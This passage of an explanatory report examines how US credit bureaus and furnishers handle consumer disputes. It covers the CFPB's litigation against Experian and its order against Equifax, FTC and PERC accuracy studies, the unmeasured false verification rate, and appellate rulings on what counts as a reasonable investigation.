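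Looser matching would cause other errors. Someone can owe the same clinic for two separate treatments, and a bureau that blocked the second debt because it resembled the first would hide accurate information. Instead of blocking a likely match, the bureau could treat it as a possible reinsertion, ask the new collector to certify the debt, and tell the consumer. That would catch many returning debts with little risk to accurate ones.

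Some furnishers could also undo a correction at Equifax without selling anything, because the company let them submit bulk updates that overwrote information it might already have corrected. Equifax had no dispute code for complaints that an entry had come back. It typically treated them as first disputes, even when the consumer explained exactly what had happened. To find the earlier dispute, an employee had to piece together the outcome from several systems.

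### The Experian lawsuit so far

Experian asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2025, calling it an "attempt to legislate through enforcement", according to the legal news service Law360. It argued that the CFPB had supervised it for years without objecting to these practices, and had even praised its use of automated procedures. Judge Michelle Williams Court rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025), reasoning that an agency does not lose the right to enforce a law because it has declined to do so before.

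Experian did better on the question of harm. The CFPB's *Complaint* (2025), the original version of the lawsuit, accused Experian of unfair practices as well as violations of the FCRA. Two of the unfairness claims were that Experian distorted consumers' disputes when it passed them on and that it deferred too much to furnishers. A practice is legally unfair only if it causes substantial injury or is likely to. The judge found that the CFPB had described only a risk of injury. It had not alleged that furnishers reached wrong answers because of Experian's codes, or that Experian's reliance on furnishers had led to inaccurate reports. She dismissed both claims but allowed the CFPB to rewrite them.

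The CFPB's next version of the complaint, in June, revived the claim about deference and added that the practice leaves false balances and account statuses in people's reports. It dropped the claim that distorting disputes is an unfair practice, and the CFPB's summary of the second amended complaint, filed in August, doesn't include that claim either. But the June complaint still used the same facts about misleading codes and missing documents, including the website menu with no option for a settled debt, to support a claim under the FCRA.

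The judge had already ruled that the CFPB could bring such claims without alleging that any particular report was wrong, although a consumer suing under the same provisions would have to show an error. The CFPB could therefore win much of its case without anyone measuring how often Experian confirms false entries.

The CFPB and Experian also disputed whether some claims were filed too late. The CFPB has three years to sue after it discovers a violation, and some of its claims concerned events between 2018 and 2021. It had signed agreements with the company to pause the deadline, but the latest one named Experian Holdings instead of Experian Information Solutions, the business that runs the bureau. The judge dismissed those claims in August 2025. The ruling did not cover the claims about continuing practices, although Martinez reported for Reuters that the judge had dismissed the lawsuit.

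The CFPB then explained that Experian's lawyers had asked it to direct its demands for information to Experian Information Solutions because the other company had no employees. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California found it plausible that both sides had left out the name by mistake, in its October *Order Denying Defendant’s Partial Motion to Dismiss and Motion to Strike* (2025). The claims survived, and Experian filed its answer in November.

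The lawsuit has also continued despite a change of policy at the CFPB. The agency tried to pause the case in March 2025, but the judge refused. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), the agency dismissed six other enforcement actions involving credit reporting but continued this one. In January 2026, the judge struck some of Experian's defenses and kept others. As of July 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence, and the allegations had not been tested at trial.

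### Which faults ended and which lasted

The argument about time limits had a useful side effect. The judge had to separate conduct that had ended from conduct that, according to the CFPB, was still going on. The Equifax order also gives dates for some faults, which allows a rough comparison:

| Fault | Bureau | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding disputes late | Experian (alleged) | January 2018 to October 2021 |
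| Deleting entries instead of investigating on time | Experian (alleged) | February 2019 to February 2020 |
| Ignoring identity theft papers filed online | Equifax | 2017 to 2019, then strict undisclosed rules |
| Describing finished investigations as open | Equifax | February 2022 to May 2023 |
| Deferring to furnishers despite contrary evidence | Both (alleged at Experian) | Continuing when the CFPB acted |
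| Letting new furnishers reinsert deleted debts | Both (alleged at Experian) | Continuing when the CFPB acted |

Most of the faults that ended were failures to meet a deadline, open a file or send the right form letter, which a company can detect from its own logs. To detect excessive deference to furnishers, it has to find out whether the furnisher was right, which takes the kind of investigation the system was built to avoid. This pattern is based on only a handful of faults at two companies, and confusing results letters don't fit it, since they were easy to spot and still persisted.

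A regulator can miss a fault even when the logs clearly record it. The CFPB says it discovered the late disputes only through an examination that began in February 2021, three years after the delays started. Experian contests this timing and submitted the CFPB's annual supervisory reports on bureaus and furnishers to argue that the agency knew about the violations by October 2021 at the latest. The judge did not think the reports plainly established that.

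### Four kinds of fault

Most of these failures involve lost information, ignored evidence, deference or missing memory. The differences matter because each needs a different remedy.

| Fault | What happens | Would a more careful reader at the bureau help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | The dispute reaches the furnisher as a vague or misleading code | Only if the reader sees the consumer's own account and can pass it on |
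| Ignored evidence | The bureau has a relevant document but does not read it or refuses to count it | Yes, if the rules on proof allow it |
| Deference | The furnisher's answer prevails even when the bureau has reason to doubt it | Only if the reader can question or overrule the furnisher |
| Missing memory | The bureau treats a repeat dispute or a returning debt as new | Only if the reader can find the earlier dispute |

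A single dispute can involve all four problems, so a bureau that fixes only one may see little improvement. If Equifax had read every uploaded receipt but still accepted whatever the furnisher answered, many of the same false entries would have stayed in people's files.

A language model that read every receipt would also be unable to overrule a furnisher without permission, or to recognize a debt that was reported again if the bureau had erased the old entry.

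One alleged failure at Experian does not fit any of the four kinds. Between June and December 2020, furnishers told the company that many accounts wrongly listed someone as a joint user. Experian's software rejected some of the furnishers' attempts to remove these people. The rejections triggered a manual review, but the agents still did not make the corrections. More than 1,700 files stayed wrong, even though the consumer and the furnisher agreed about the error.

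## How often does an automated dispute check get it wrong?

The CFPB's cases do not show how often the check confirms a wrong entry, which is the number that matters most to someone with a false debt on file. The industry has published the share of disputed entries that furnishers verify as reported, which was 22 percent in the first five months of 2004. That share does not show whether furnishers reviewed the entries carefully or confirmed them without a real review.

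### Two checks with the same total

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputed entries, 300 are wrong and 700 are right. Check A does not use the evidence and confirms 76 percent of each group. Check B confirms every right entry and only 20 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Right entries confirmed | 532 | 700 |
| Wrong entries confirmed | 228 | 60 |
| **Total verified** | **760** | **760** |
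| Right entries changed or deleted | 168 | 0 |
| Wrong entries changed or deleted | 72 | 240 |

The false verification rate is the share of wrong entries that a check confirms as right. It is 76 percent for check A (228 of 300) and 20 percent for check B (60 of 300). If a bureau published only the total, the two checks would look identical.

A lender who reads the file afterwards might instead want to know how many of the verified entries are wrong. With check A, 30 percent are wrong, the same share as before the check, so the word "verified" gives the lender no information. With check B, about 8 percent are wrong.

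The relationship can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the share of disputed entries that are wrong, *f* the false verification rate and *t* the share of right entries that the check confirms. The verified share *V* is then:

*V* = *p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × *t*

A bureau can read *V* from its own logs, but it does not know the other three values. Even if *V* were known to be 76 percent and *p* 30 percent, *f* could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. *V* can also change while the check stays the same. If credit repair companies sent in thousands of disputes about accurate debts, *p* would fall, and a careful bureau would verify a larger share of disputes.

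### The FTC follows 1,001 people through the process

In 2003, Congress told the FTC to study how accurate credit reports are. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) reviews earlier estimates, which varied widely. A 1992 industry study implied that errors had led to a refusal for only 0.24 percent of people denied credit, but it counted only people who obtained their report, disputed it and got the lender's decision reversed. A 2004 survey by the consumer group U.S. PIRG found mistakes in 79 percent of reports, including any mistake that consumers thought they had found, however trivial.

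The FTC's researchers drew a random sample from the three bureaus' databases and invited about 28,500 people. They sent extra invitations to people with low credit scores, who respond less often and tend to have more errors, so that the participants would match the national range of scores. Of those invited, 1,001 gave usable answers.

Each participant reviewed their reports by phone with a trained study associate. An alleged error counted as "potentially material" if it concerned the kind of information that affects a credit score. For each of these, the associate drafted a letter to the bureau explaining the error and how to correct it, and the participant signed and mailed it. At least eight weeks later, the researchers pulled new reports to see what had changed. FICO, which produces a widely used credit score, then recalculated the score on a frozen copy of the original file, so that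 ordinary events, such as a new payment, would not be mistaken for an effect of the dispute.

| What happened | Participants | Share of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one potentially material error | 263 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had at least one credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better credit tier for car loans | 52 | 5% |

The last row matters because lenders often set prices by tier. In May 2012, FICO's website showed rates for five-year car loans ranging from 3.7 percent for people with the best scores to 17.3 percent for those scoring between 500 and 589. But half of the 195 reports whose scores rose gained fewer than 15 points.

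One participant decided not to dispute. Of the remaining 262, 206 (79 percent) got some change, which is hard to reconcile with a system that simply confirms everything. However, *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which also published Wu's report, describes bureaus that consistently accept whatever the furnisher answers. Both accounts can be true, because a bureau that always defers to the furnisher will still correct an entry whenever the furnisher agrees to it.

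The result is less favorable when counted by item. The bureaus changed 864 of the 1,561 disputed items whose outcomes the researchers knew, or 55 percent. Only 97 people had all of their disputes addressed, while 109 got some of the changes they requested and 56 got none. The researchers could not confirm that 13 of those 56 had mailed their letters.

These disputes were also better prepared than most. An expert had helped each person read the report, cleared up some misunderstandings before they became disputes, and written a letter asking for a specific correction. Someone choosing from a menu on a bureau's website gets none of this help. The FTC's figures may therefore make the process look more accurate than it is for ordinary consumers, although clerks still had to turn the letters into codes.

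### Why the study could not see false verifications

The researchers counted an error as confirmed when a bureau changed the report in response to the dispute. This made the study practical because nobody had to track down old receipts or court files. But because the study relied on the dispute process to determine which disputes were right, it could not test whether that process was accurate.

The FTC's method would find 240 confirmed errors in the 1,000 disputes above under either check. With check B, all 240 would be real errors, though the check would miss 60 others. With check A, only 72 would be real, and the other 168 would be accurate entries that the bureau had changed. A bureau that rejected every dispute would get the best result, because the study would find no confirmed errors in its reports.

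The FTC acknowledged much of this. It explained that it had observed only whether an item changed, and that some furnishers may change data automatically when a consumer disputes it. It could not tell whether an entry was removed because someone investigated it or because the furnisher failed to verify it. It also warned that people whose disputes failed might still have false entries on file. But elsewhere in the same report, the FTC wrote that unchanged reports "imply that there was no actual material error", which follows only if the dispute process never verifies a false entry.

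Even when a bureau changes a disputed item, the change may not correct the error. When participants asked a bureau to alter an item instead of removing it, the bureau made the requested change 28 percent of the time and a different change 30 percent of the time. Some of the different changes may have fixed the problem in another way, such as by deleting an account whose balance was wrong, but others may have left an error in place.

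The FTC also calculated how scores would have changed if participants had been right about everything they disputed. Scores would have risen on 11.6 percent of all reports, but they actually rose on 6.6 percent. The gap was wider for large gains. 150 reports would have gained 25 points or more, but only 62 did. This could mean that the process often fails on the errors that do the most damage, or that people are more likely to dispute a true entry when it hurts their score badly. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

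### The same item at different bureaus

One part of the study does reveal mistakes without anyone having to know the truth. Participants often found the same alleged error in two or three of their reports and disputed it with each bureau. The bureaus did not always reach the same result:

| Outcome | Disputed at two bureaus (199 items) | Disputed at three bureaus (177 items) |
|---|---|---|
| All settled it in the consumer's favor | 44.2% | 31.1% |
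| The bureaus took different actions | 22.6% | 30.5% |
| All left it unchanged | 33.2% | 38.4% |

If one bureau deletes a debt as false and another keeps it as true, at least one of them is wrong. The percentages in the middle row correspond to 45 and 54 items, so there were 99 such splits among 929 separate outcomes. If each split contains at least one mistake, at least about 11 percent of the outcomes were wrong.

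This minimum is uncertain because the FTC appears to have counted cases where one bureau removed an item and another corrected it as splits, though both responses could be reasonable. The entries may also have differed slightly between bureaus. And a split doesn't show which bureau made the mistake. The one that kept the debt may have falsely verified it, or the one that deleted it may have removed accurate information because the furnisher missed a deadline.

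Agreement between bureaus does not prove accuracy either. Bureaus that receive a dispute about the same debt usually ask the same furnisher, and a furnisher with an inaccurate record can mislead all three. It is surprising that the bureaus disagreed so often, since they receive copies of one another's changes, though they do not have to use them.

### The people who still disagreed in 2015

In the 2012 study, 165 people had at least one disputed item that was not changed. The FTC surveyed 121 of them for a follow-up published in 2015. Of those, 37 (31 percent) accepted that the original information was correct, and the other 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong.

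Some of the 84 may have been wrong because they misremembered a late payment or misunderstood how a creditor reports a closed account, and people have an obvious reason to doubt an entry that costs them money. The 37 are not a reliable count of correct verifications either. Some probably found paperwork that settled the matter, while others may have given in after a bureau repeatedly told them they were wrong. Carmen Dixon-Rollins, whose settled rent debt TransUnion repeatedly verified, would have been counted among the people who did not accept the result.

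Still, the survey gives some idea of what the 2012 results could be hiding. The bureaus left 697 of the 1,561 items unchanged. If we assume that every item they did change was really wrong, the false verification rate depends on how many of those 697 were wrong too:

| Share of unchanged items that were wrong | False verification rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Half | 29% |
| 70 percent | 36% |
| All | 45% |

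The third row uses the share of people in the follow-up who still thought something was wrong. That share is probably too high as a rate for items, because a person with four unchanged entries would count as dissatisfied even if only one of them were false. But if some of the changed items were correct before they were changed, every rate in the table except the first would be higher. The figures show that the best study available is compatible with a process that almost never confirms an error and with one that confirms a third of errors or more, but none of them is an estimate of the real rate.

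Of the 84 people in the follow-up who still saw an error, 42 planned to drop the dispute, 38 planned to continue and four were undecided. A bureau that measured its mistakes by counting repeat disputes would therefore miss about half of the people who thought it had made one.

The results on reinsertion were more reassuring. The FTC found two cases in which negative information had disappeared from people's reports after the first study and later returned, or about 1 percent of the people whose reports had changed. The rate was much higher in an earlier survey by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. In that survey, 13 percent of people who recalled winning a deletion said the information had come back, and another 15 percent did not know, according to a 2006 account by the FTC and Federal Reserve Board.

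The FTC's check deserves more weight because it did not rely on memory alone. Still, two cases are too few to give a precise rate, and debts that collectors sell may return more often than other entries. The CFPB later found weaknesses in Equifax's matching rules that could let deleted debts return, but this is no reason to think most do.

### Why the industry's study found fewer errors

A year before the FTC's report, the Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC), a research group, published a similar study with money from CDIA, the bureaus' trade association. Turner, Walker and Varghese, in *U.S. Consumer Credit Reports*, had consumers review their own reports, dispute any errors and see what happened to their scores. The study covered 2,338 people and 3,876 reports. Measured per report, its results were mostly lower than the FTC's:

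| | FTC | PERC |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with any possible error | 23.9% | 19.1% |
| Reports with a material dispute filed | 19.3% | 5.4% |
| Disputed reports that changed | 70% | 86% |
| Reports whose score rose | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| Reports that moved to a better credit tier | 2.2% | 0.5% |

People in the two studies noticed possible errors at fairly similar rates, but those in the FTC's study were much more likely to file a dispute. PERC's participants worked from written instructions and had to write to the bureaus themselves. About two-thirds of those who found a possible error confirmed that they had filed a dispute. In the FTC's study, participants only had to sign and mail a letter, and 91 percent confirmed sending it.

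The samples also differed. PERC recruited from a market research panel and matched its sample to the census, not to the distribution of credit scores. As a result, 53 percent of its participants scored above 800 on the scale it used, compared with 42 percent of consumers nationally. People with high scores tend to have fewer errors in their credit reports.

Turner, Varghese and colleagues later argued in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (2013) that these differences explain most of the gap. If the people who never filed had won as often as those who did, the share of PERC's reports with a higher score would have been 6.4 percent, almost the same as the FTC's. The FTC had already given a reason to doubt that assumption. When PERC asked the remaining participants why they did not plan to dispute, 61 percent said the error was too minor or they weren't sure it was an error. Such people would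 probably have won less often than those who filed.

The third row of the table is the most useful for judging the dispute process, because PERC's participants succeeded more often even though they disputed less. This is probably because people who had to do the work themselves pursued only their strongest cases. Disputes handled by the same bureaus in the same period could therefore succeed 70 or 86 percent of the time depending on who filed them, so neither figure by itself measures the quality of the check.

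Turner and colleagues also wrote that the similarity of the two studies "corroborates and validates each". The similarity does support their main finding, that possible errors in credit reports are fairly common but large effects on scores are rare. It is much weaker evidence that the dispute process reaches the right answer, because both studies treated a change as confirmation of an error, and two studies that share a flawed measure can agree closely. In the 2013 paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledged that neither study was designed to examine how well disputes are resolved. They noted that some furnishers change disputed data by default, whatever their records show, and that others let their own records override a consumer's bank statements. The first practice makes errors look more common than they are, and the second makes them look rarer. They did not know which was more widespread.

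They also warned against comparing rates per person with rates per report, which news coverage had often mixed up. The FTC found that 13 percent of reports were changed, but 21 percent of people had at least one report changed, since most people have three. Combining data from more companies also makes a file more likely to contain an error. If ten companies each have an error in 1 percent of their customers' records, nearly 10 percent of files that combine all ten will contain an error, even though no company's own error rate has risen.

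Both studies also missed most errors that help consumers, because few people will report a late payment that a bureau left off their file. Scores fell for 17 percent of disputed reports in PERC's study, compared with 3 percent in the FTC's, where associates had warned people that a dispute could backfire. A false verification rate would also miss most errors that help consumers, since it covers only disputed entries.

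### What the CFPB could see in five million files

The CFPB has a much larger source of data than either study, a sample of about five million anonymous credit records from one bureau. *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, by CFPB researcher Sandler (2021), examines accounts with a code that marks them as disputed. Among accounts opened between 2012 and 2019, 2.1 percent of general credit cards had carried this code at least once, compared with 0.81 percent of student loans, 0.75 percent of car loans and 0.5 percent of store cards. Debts in collection had the highest rate, at almost 5 percent.

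In neighborhoods where most residents were Black, 2.8 percent of car loans had been flagged, compared with 0.8 percent in mostly white neighborhoods. The gap narrowed but remained after Sandler controlled for age, credit score and local income. People in mostly Black neighborhoods may face more errors, check their reports more often after being refused credit, or wait longer for furnishers to clear the flag. A national false verification rate could hide such differences.

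Accounts had typically been on file for more than two years before the first flag appeared. Credit scores rose afterward by an average of 3 to 13 points, depending on the type of account. But a tenth of the people with flags lost 30 points or more, and another tenth gained more than 40. Scores change for many reasons, and the data cannot show which of these changes came from the dispute.

The final outcomes are just as hard to interpret. About 40 percent of flagged student loans disappeared from people's files within four years. Many loans without flags disappeared too, often because the borrower had combined several loans into one, so not every disappearance means a dispute succeeded. The 13 percent that disappeared in the first quarter after the flag are more likely to be related to the dispute. More than 40 percent of flagged car loans were closed with the flag still attached, in many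 cases because the borrower had paid off the loan on schedule.

The data also have a gap that makes the bureaus look worse. The CFPB receives a snapshot every three months, so it can miss a dispute that a furnisher resolves within a few weeks. If the furnisher deletes the account between snapshots, the account disappears from the data without ever showing a flag. The sample therefore omits some of the quickest and clearest wins for consumers. The flag also doesn't include the reason for a dispute, so researchers can't tell from the five million files whether any disputed entry was true.

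### Newer figures and a missing audit

The CFPB passes consumers' complaints to the credit bureaus and publishes how they respond. These complaints are separate from ordinary disputes, although many concern the same errors. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of them in the consumer's favor in 2024 but less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, which had just agreed to the CFPB's order, showed no similar decline.

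A falling success rate is ambiguous in the same way as a rising share of verified disputes. The bureaus say that many complaints are illegitimate and that credit repair companies file a large number of them. A large increase in bad complaints would lower the success rate even at a careful bureau. But we would then expect a drop at Equifax too, unless the bad complaints went mainly to its competitors. TransUnion adds that it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to a different internal channel. Experian did not answer specific questions about its decline.

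If the complaints Experian received in 2024 and 2025 were about equally deserving, it must have wrongly granted many in 2024 or wrongly refused many in 2025. The published data don't show which, because they record the company's response but not whether the credit report entry was true.

Other recent studies count errors in credit reports but don't test whether disputes correct them. NCLC writes that Consumer Reports studies from 2021 and 2024 found error rates similar to the FTC's. Sandler puts the 2021 figure for errors in account information at 11 percent of the people surveyed, and thinks it is probably too low because the sample overrepresented groups that tend to have fewer errors.

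No known published audit has compared a sample of verified entries with independently gathered documents, such as court files, bank records and settlement letters, or tested whether the dispute process catches errors planted by researchers. Turner and colleagues suggested adding false entries to credit reports, but to test how well consumers spot mistakes, not how well bureaus and furnishers correct them. They described disputes over true negative information as "a he said/she said scenario" that only thorough auditing could resolve. A bureau or regulator may have carried out such an audit privately.

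Without a measured false verification rate, nobody outside the industry can say whether it is closer to 5 percent or 50, or whether debt collectors confirm more false entries than banks do. It is also impossible to tell whether automation made the check less accurate. The paper system was slower and let more disputes lapse unanswered, but there is no measured rate for it either.

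## What do courts count as a real investigation?

Nobody can give a judge a false verification rate either. When a consumer sues, the court examines the steps that staff at the bureau or the furnisher took in that one dispute and decides whether the investigation was reasonable. The FCRA does not spell out those steps, so judges have worked out the standard case by case. Most of the important rulings come from the federal courts of appeals, called circuits. Each circuit sets the law for trial courts in its region, so the rules can differ from one state to another.

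### Six minutes and 75 cents

In the summer of 1993, somebody applied for three credit cards in the name of Jennifer Cushman, a college student from Pennsylvania. The applicant, possibly a member of her household, knew her Social Security number and address and ran up about $2,400 on the cards. The Third Circuit gave this account in *Cushman v. Trans Union Corp* (1997), viewing the disputed evidence in the light most favorable to her.

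Cushman heard about the debts from a bill collector in August 1994 and told TransUnion that she had never applied for the cards. A clerk phoned American Express and Chase to ask whether the name, Social Security number and address in their records matched the ones on her credit report. They did, and Cushman had not opened a fraud investigation with either company, so TransUnion kept both entries. The clerk could not reach Citibank, so TransUnion deleted that entry. Cushman wrote again and offered to sign sworn statements, but TransUnion only repeated its inquiry. The following April, TransUnion reached Citibank, verified the debt and restored the entry.

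This check could not have detected the fraud, because a thief who applies with the victim's details creates a record that matches the victim. In September 1995, Cushman complained to the three card companies herself. A Citibank employee compared her handwriting with the application and concluded that the card was fraudulent. The other two companies came to similar conclusions, and TransUnion deleted the entries.

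TransUnion paid its clerks $7.50 an hour and expected them to complete ten investigations an hour, which allowed six minutes and 75 cents in wages for each. Wu later reported that one bureau had cut the rate it paid an outside company to 57 cents per dispute letter.

The trial judge ruled for TransUnion as soon as Cushman had presented her evidence. The Third Circuit reversed, holding that a reinvestigation must involve more than "merely parroting" what the source of the information tells the bureau. A bureau already has to take reasonable care when it first accepts an entry, so the right to dispute would add little if the bureau could respond by asking the same source the same question. Whether a bureau must look further depends partly on whether the consumer has warned it that the source may be unreliable, and partly on how the cost of checking compares with the harm an error could do.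 A jury would have to decide whether TransUnion had done enough in Cushman's case.

### Weighing the cost against the harm

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a bureau spends $25 to obtain a card application and compare the signatures, that this check exposes 60 percent of frauds, and that a false entry costs the consumer $3,000 in worse loan terms. The expected benefit of the check is the chance that the entry is false, multiplied by 60 percent and by $3,000.

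| Dispute | Chance the entry is false | Expected harm avoided | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with no details | 1% | $18 | $25 |
| Specific claim of fraud | 10% | $180 | $25 |
| Specific claim with supporting papers | 40% | $720 | $25 |

The check is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above about 1.4 percent, which would justify it for the second and third disputes but not the first. A bureau with a million disputes a month would spend $25 million a month checking them all, so it has good reason to be selective. But it then needs to know which row each dispute belongs in, and it loses much of that information when it reduces a letter to a code.

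The bureau pays the $25 while the consumer suffers the $3,000 loss. A bureau that considered only its own costs would skip the check in every row, unless it expected to be sued.

Juries usually don't have numbers like these. They also see a dispute only after a lawyer has gathered strong evidence that the entry was wrong, which can make the risk of error look more obvious than it was to a clerk with a pile of letters. Bureaus can fairly object that almost any skipped check looks careless in hindsight.

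### A bank that checked its own screen

In *Linda Johnson v. MBNA America Bank, NA* (2004), the Fourth Circuit applied the same weighing to furnishers. Johnson's husband filed for bankruptcy in December 2000, and MBNA told her she now owed about $17,000 on a credit card account opened before they were married. She replied that she had been allowed to use the card but had never applied for the account.

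Two of the three bureaus passed this on clearly. TransUnion, for example, told MBNA that Johnson had never signed for the account and was only an authorized user. Equifax said only that she disputed the balance. MBNA's agents looked up the account in their computer system, confirmed the name and address, and found a code that made Johnson solely responsible for the debt, which was exactly what she was disputing. They verified the entry to all three bureaus. They testified that they never looked beyond this system to documents such as the original application.

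MBNA argued that the law required an "investigation" but set no standard for its quality, so a brief look at the records was enough. The judges consulted a dictionary, which defined an investigation as a detailed inquiry, and saw little sense in a dispute system that allowed superficial ones. They upheld the jury's award of $90,300.

MBNA also argued that a better search would have been pointless because it kept applications for only five years. The Fourth Circuit answered that MBNA could have told the bureaus it could not conclusively verify that Johnson owed the debt. The law then requires a bureau to delete or modify the entry. Under this reasoning, a missing document can help the consumer, but only if the checker is willing to say that the debt can't be verified. A system that compares a form with a database will rarely give that answer, because the database nearly always contains some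 record.

### A careful investigation can reach the wrong answer

In 2009, the Ninth Circuit found in *Gorman v. Wolpoff & Abramson* that MBNA had conducted a reasonable investigation. John Gorman had refused to pay for a satellite television system that he considered defective. MBNA raised his complaint with the merchant, who answered that Gorman had not returned the goods. When the credit bureaus later forwarded Gorman's disputes, MBNA's staff reviewed their notes of that inquiry and confirmed the debt. The court held that an investigation is not unreasonable just because its conclusion turns out to be wrong. It did let Gorman pursue a separate claim that MBNA had failed to report the debt as disputed.

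In both cases, MBNA's staff relied on the company's own records. Its notes on Gorman described an earlier inquiry into his complaint, but the code on Johnson's account only repeated the conclusion she was challenging.

The Ninth Circuit's rule is sensible, since even a careful person with incomplete evidence will sometimes be wrong. But it means a consumer cannot win merely by proving that a furnisher confirmed a false debt.

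The Second Circuit's *Suluki v. Credit One Bank, NA* (2025) is even more favorable to the furnisher. Khalilah Suluki claimed that her mother had opened a credit card in her name without permission. Credit One's investigators did considerably more than MBNA's had done for Johnson, reviewing Suluki's letter, fraud scores, phone records, an outside database and the payment history. One of them testified that consistent on-time payments are very unusual in identity theft. The mother had also told the bank by phone that she and her daughter had opened the account together.

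The judges agreed that a jury could believe either woman. But they ruled that Suluki had no case even if the mother had acted without permission, because no reasonable investigation would have led the bank to a different conclusion. TransUnion had made a similar argument about Carmen Dixon-Rollins's settled debt, and a jury was free to reject it. In Suluki's case, the judges accepted the argument without a trial, so they never decided whether Credit One's investigation was reasonable.

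The payment history and the mother's statement were real evidence for the bank, but some of its other evidence was weaker. A mother and daughter can easily share an address and a phone number, so these links do little to show which of them applied. In 2017, a trial judge in Virginia found it unreasonable for the same bank to rely on matching personal details when the suspected thief was a relative. The Second Circuit said that a single trial court's ruling was not authoritative enough to make the bank's conduct willful. It also faulted Suluki for not sending a police report, although officers had told her they could not take one without paperwork from Credit One.

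The CFPB and the FTC supported Suluki, arguing that a furnisher needs enough evidence to support its conclusion that an entry is true. The judges answered that Credit One had enough. When the evidence is thin, it matters a great deal whether the furnisher must justify the word "verified" or the consumer must prove that a better inquiry would have cleared her.

### When the dispute is about the law

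Some consumers agree with the bureau about what happened but deny that they legally owe the money. For example, a tenant may argue that the lease did not allow a charge. Bureaus and furnishers have long replied that they are not courts.

*Reasonable Reinvestigation, Not Legal Adjudication* (Sarvadi, 2026) argues for this position. Bureaus cannot compel testimony or demand documents, and they have no authority to settle unclear questions of law. Furnishers know more about the account, but their powers are limited too. The consumer can instead sue the creditor. Sarvadi is an industry lawyer who represented the bureaus' trade association, CDIA, in one of the cases below. CDIA itself quotes a 2020 Seventh Circuit ruling that no amount of resources could enable TransUnion to act as a tribunal.

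The CFPB and the FTC took the opposing view in *Ritz v. Nissan-Infiniti LT*, a brief they submitted to the Third Circuit. They argued that furnishers must also investigate disputes that can be labeled as legal, and that excusing furnishers from doing so would leave more errors in credit reports. Some judges have added that furnishers could avoid their duty by describing an inconvenient dispute as a legal one.

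The label is hard to apply to an actual dispute, as the Fourth Circuit's *Shelby Roberts v. Carter-Young, Inc.* (2025) shows. The case had not reached trial, so the facts here are Roberts's allegations. She moved out of an apartment in North Carolina after a disagreement over when her lease ended. The landlord kept her $500 deposit and billed her another $791.14 for damage, including the cost of a new stove. She believed the landlord had invented the charges in retaliation.

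Roberts disputed the debt with all three bureaus, which forwarded her disputes to Carter-Young, the collection agency. Several times, Carter-Young asked the landlord whether the debt was valid, the landlord confirmed it, and Carter-Young passed the answer on. Roberts then sued the landlord in small claims court. When her father asked Carter-Young to delete the debt, its manager replied by asking whether they would withdraw the suit. The landlord eventually settled and told Carter-Young to remove the entry.

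The trial court dismissed Roberts's later suit against Carter-Young because it considered her dispute a legal one. The Fourth Circuit revived the case. "Furnishers are not tribunals," it wrote, but they can investigate anything that is "objectively and readily verifiable", including some legal questions. Under this test, Carter-Young might well have to find out whether the landlord had bought a stove, which a receipt could show, but it would not have to decide whether the landlord had acted out of spite. The judges left the trial court to sort her claims this way. They added that a furnisher sometimes has to begin investigating before it can tell whether a dispute is verifiable.

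Other circuits have taken different positions:

| Circuit | Ruling | Position |
|---|---|---|
| First | *Chiang*, 2010 | Furnishers do not have to resolve legal questions |
| Ninth | *Gross*, 2022 | The line between legal and factual disputes may be unworkable for furnishers |
| Second | *Sessa*, 2023 | An error counts if the bureau can verify it objectively and readily |
| Eleventh | *Holden*, 2024 | Furnishers must sometimes resolve legal questions that have a straightforward answer |
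| Fourth | *Roberts*, 2025 | Legal and factual errors both count if the furnisher can verify them objectively and readily |
| Fifth | *Reyes*, 2025 | Bureaus do not have to investigate whether a debt is legally valid |
| Third | *Ritz*, 2025, and *Bandes*, 2026 | Undecided |

Part of the disagreement depends on whether the defendant is a furnisher, which usually has the contract, or a bureau, which does not. Sarvadi also sees courts moving away from a strict ban on legal disputes and toward the "objectively and readily verifiable" test.

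In the latest of these cases, the consumer admitted that he owed a credit card debt but objected to its being reported as "in collections", because a state court had dismissed the collector's lawsuit for failure to pursue it. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of his claims on May 8, 2026, according to Orrick's *Third Circuit rules ‘in collections’ designation not an ‘actionable inaccuracy’ under FCRA* (2026). The court again declined to choose a side on legal disputes, because his dispute would have failed either way.

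The bureaus are right that a clerk cannot hold a trial over a lease. That is a good reason for a bureau not to declare a debt invalid, but a weaker reason to leave the debt in the report, since the FCRA also requires bureaus to remove what they cannot verify. But if any legal objection were enough to remove a debt, people who owed money could easily hide it. Marking the entry as disputed is a possible compromise. Carter-Young had marked Roberts's debt this way from the start, and Roberts had expected the label to protect her, but she alleges that she still could not rent an apartment.

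The test also makes the legal meaning of "inaccurate" narrower than the everyday one. The Fourth Circuit stressed that a debt can be accurate under the FCRA even if it is not legally recoverable. An auditor measuring false verifications would first have to decide which meaning to use.

### A vague form can lower the standard

According to Sarvadi, the Eighth Circuit ruled in *Johnson v. Freedom Mortgage* (2026) that a furnisher's duty to investigate depends on the information in the dispute notice. If the notice is vague, a more limited investigation may be enough.

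This is fair to the furnisher, but the bureau writes the notice. If the bureau reduces a detailed letter to a general code, the furnisher may be able to satisfy the law by briefly checking the balance. The consumer would then have to sue the bureau for failing to pass on what she wrote.

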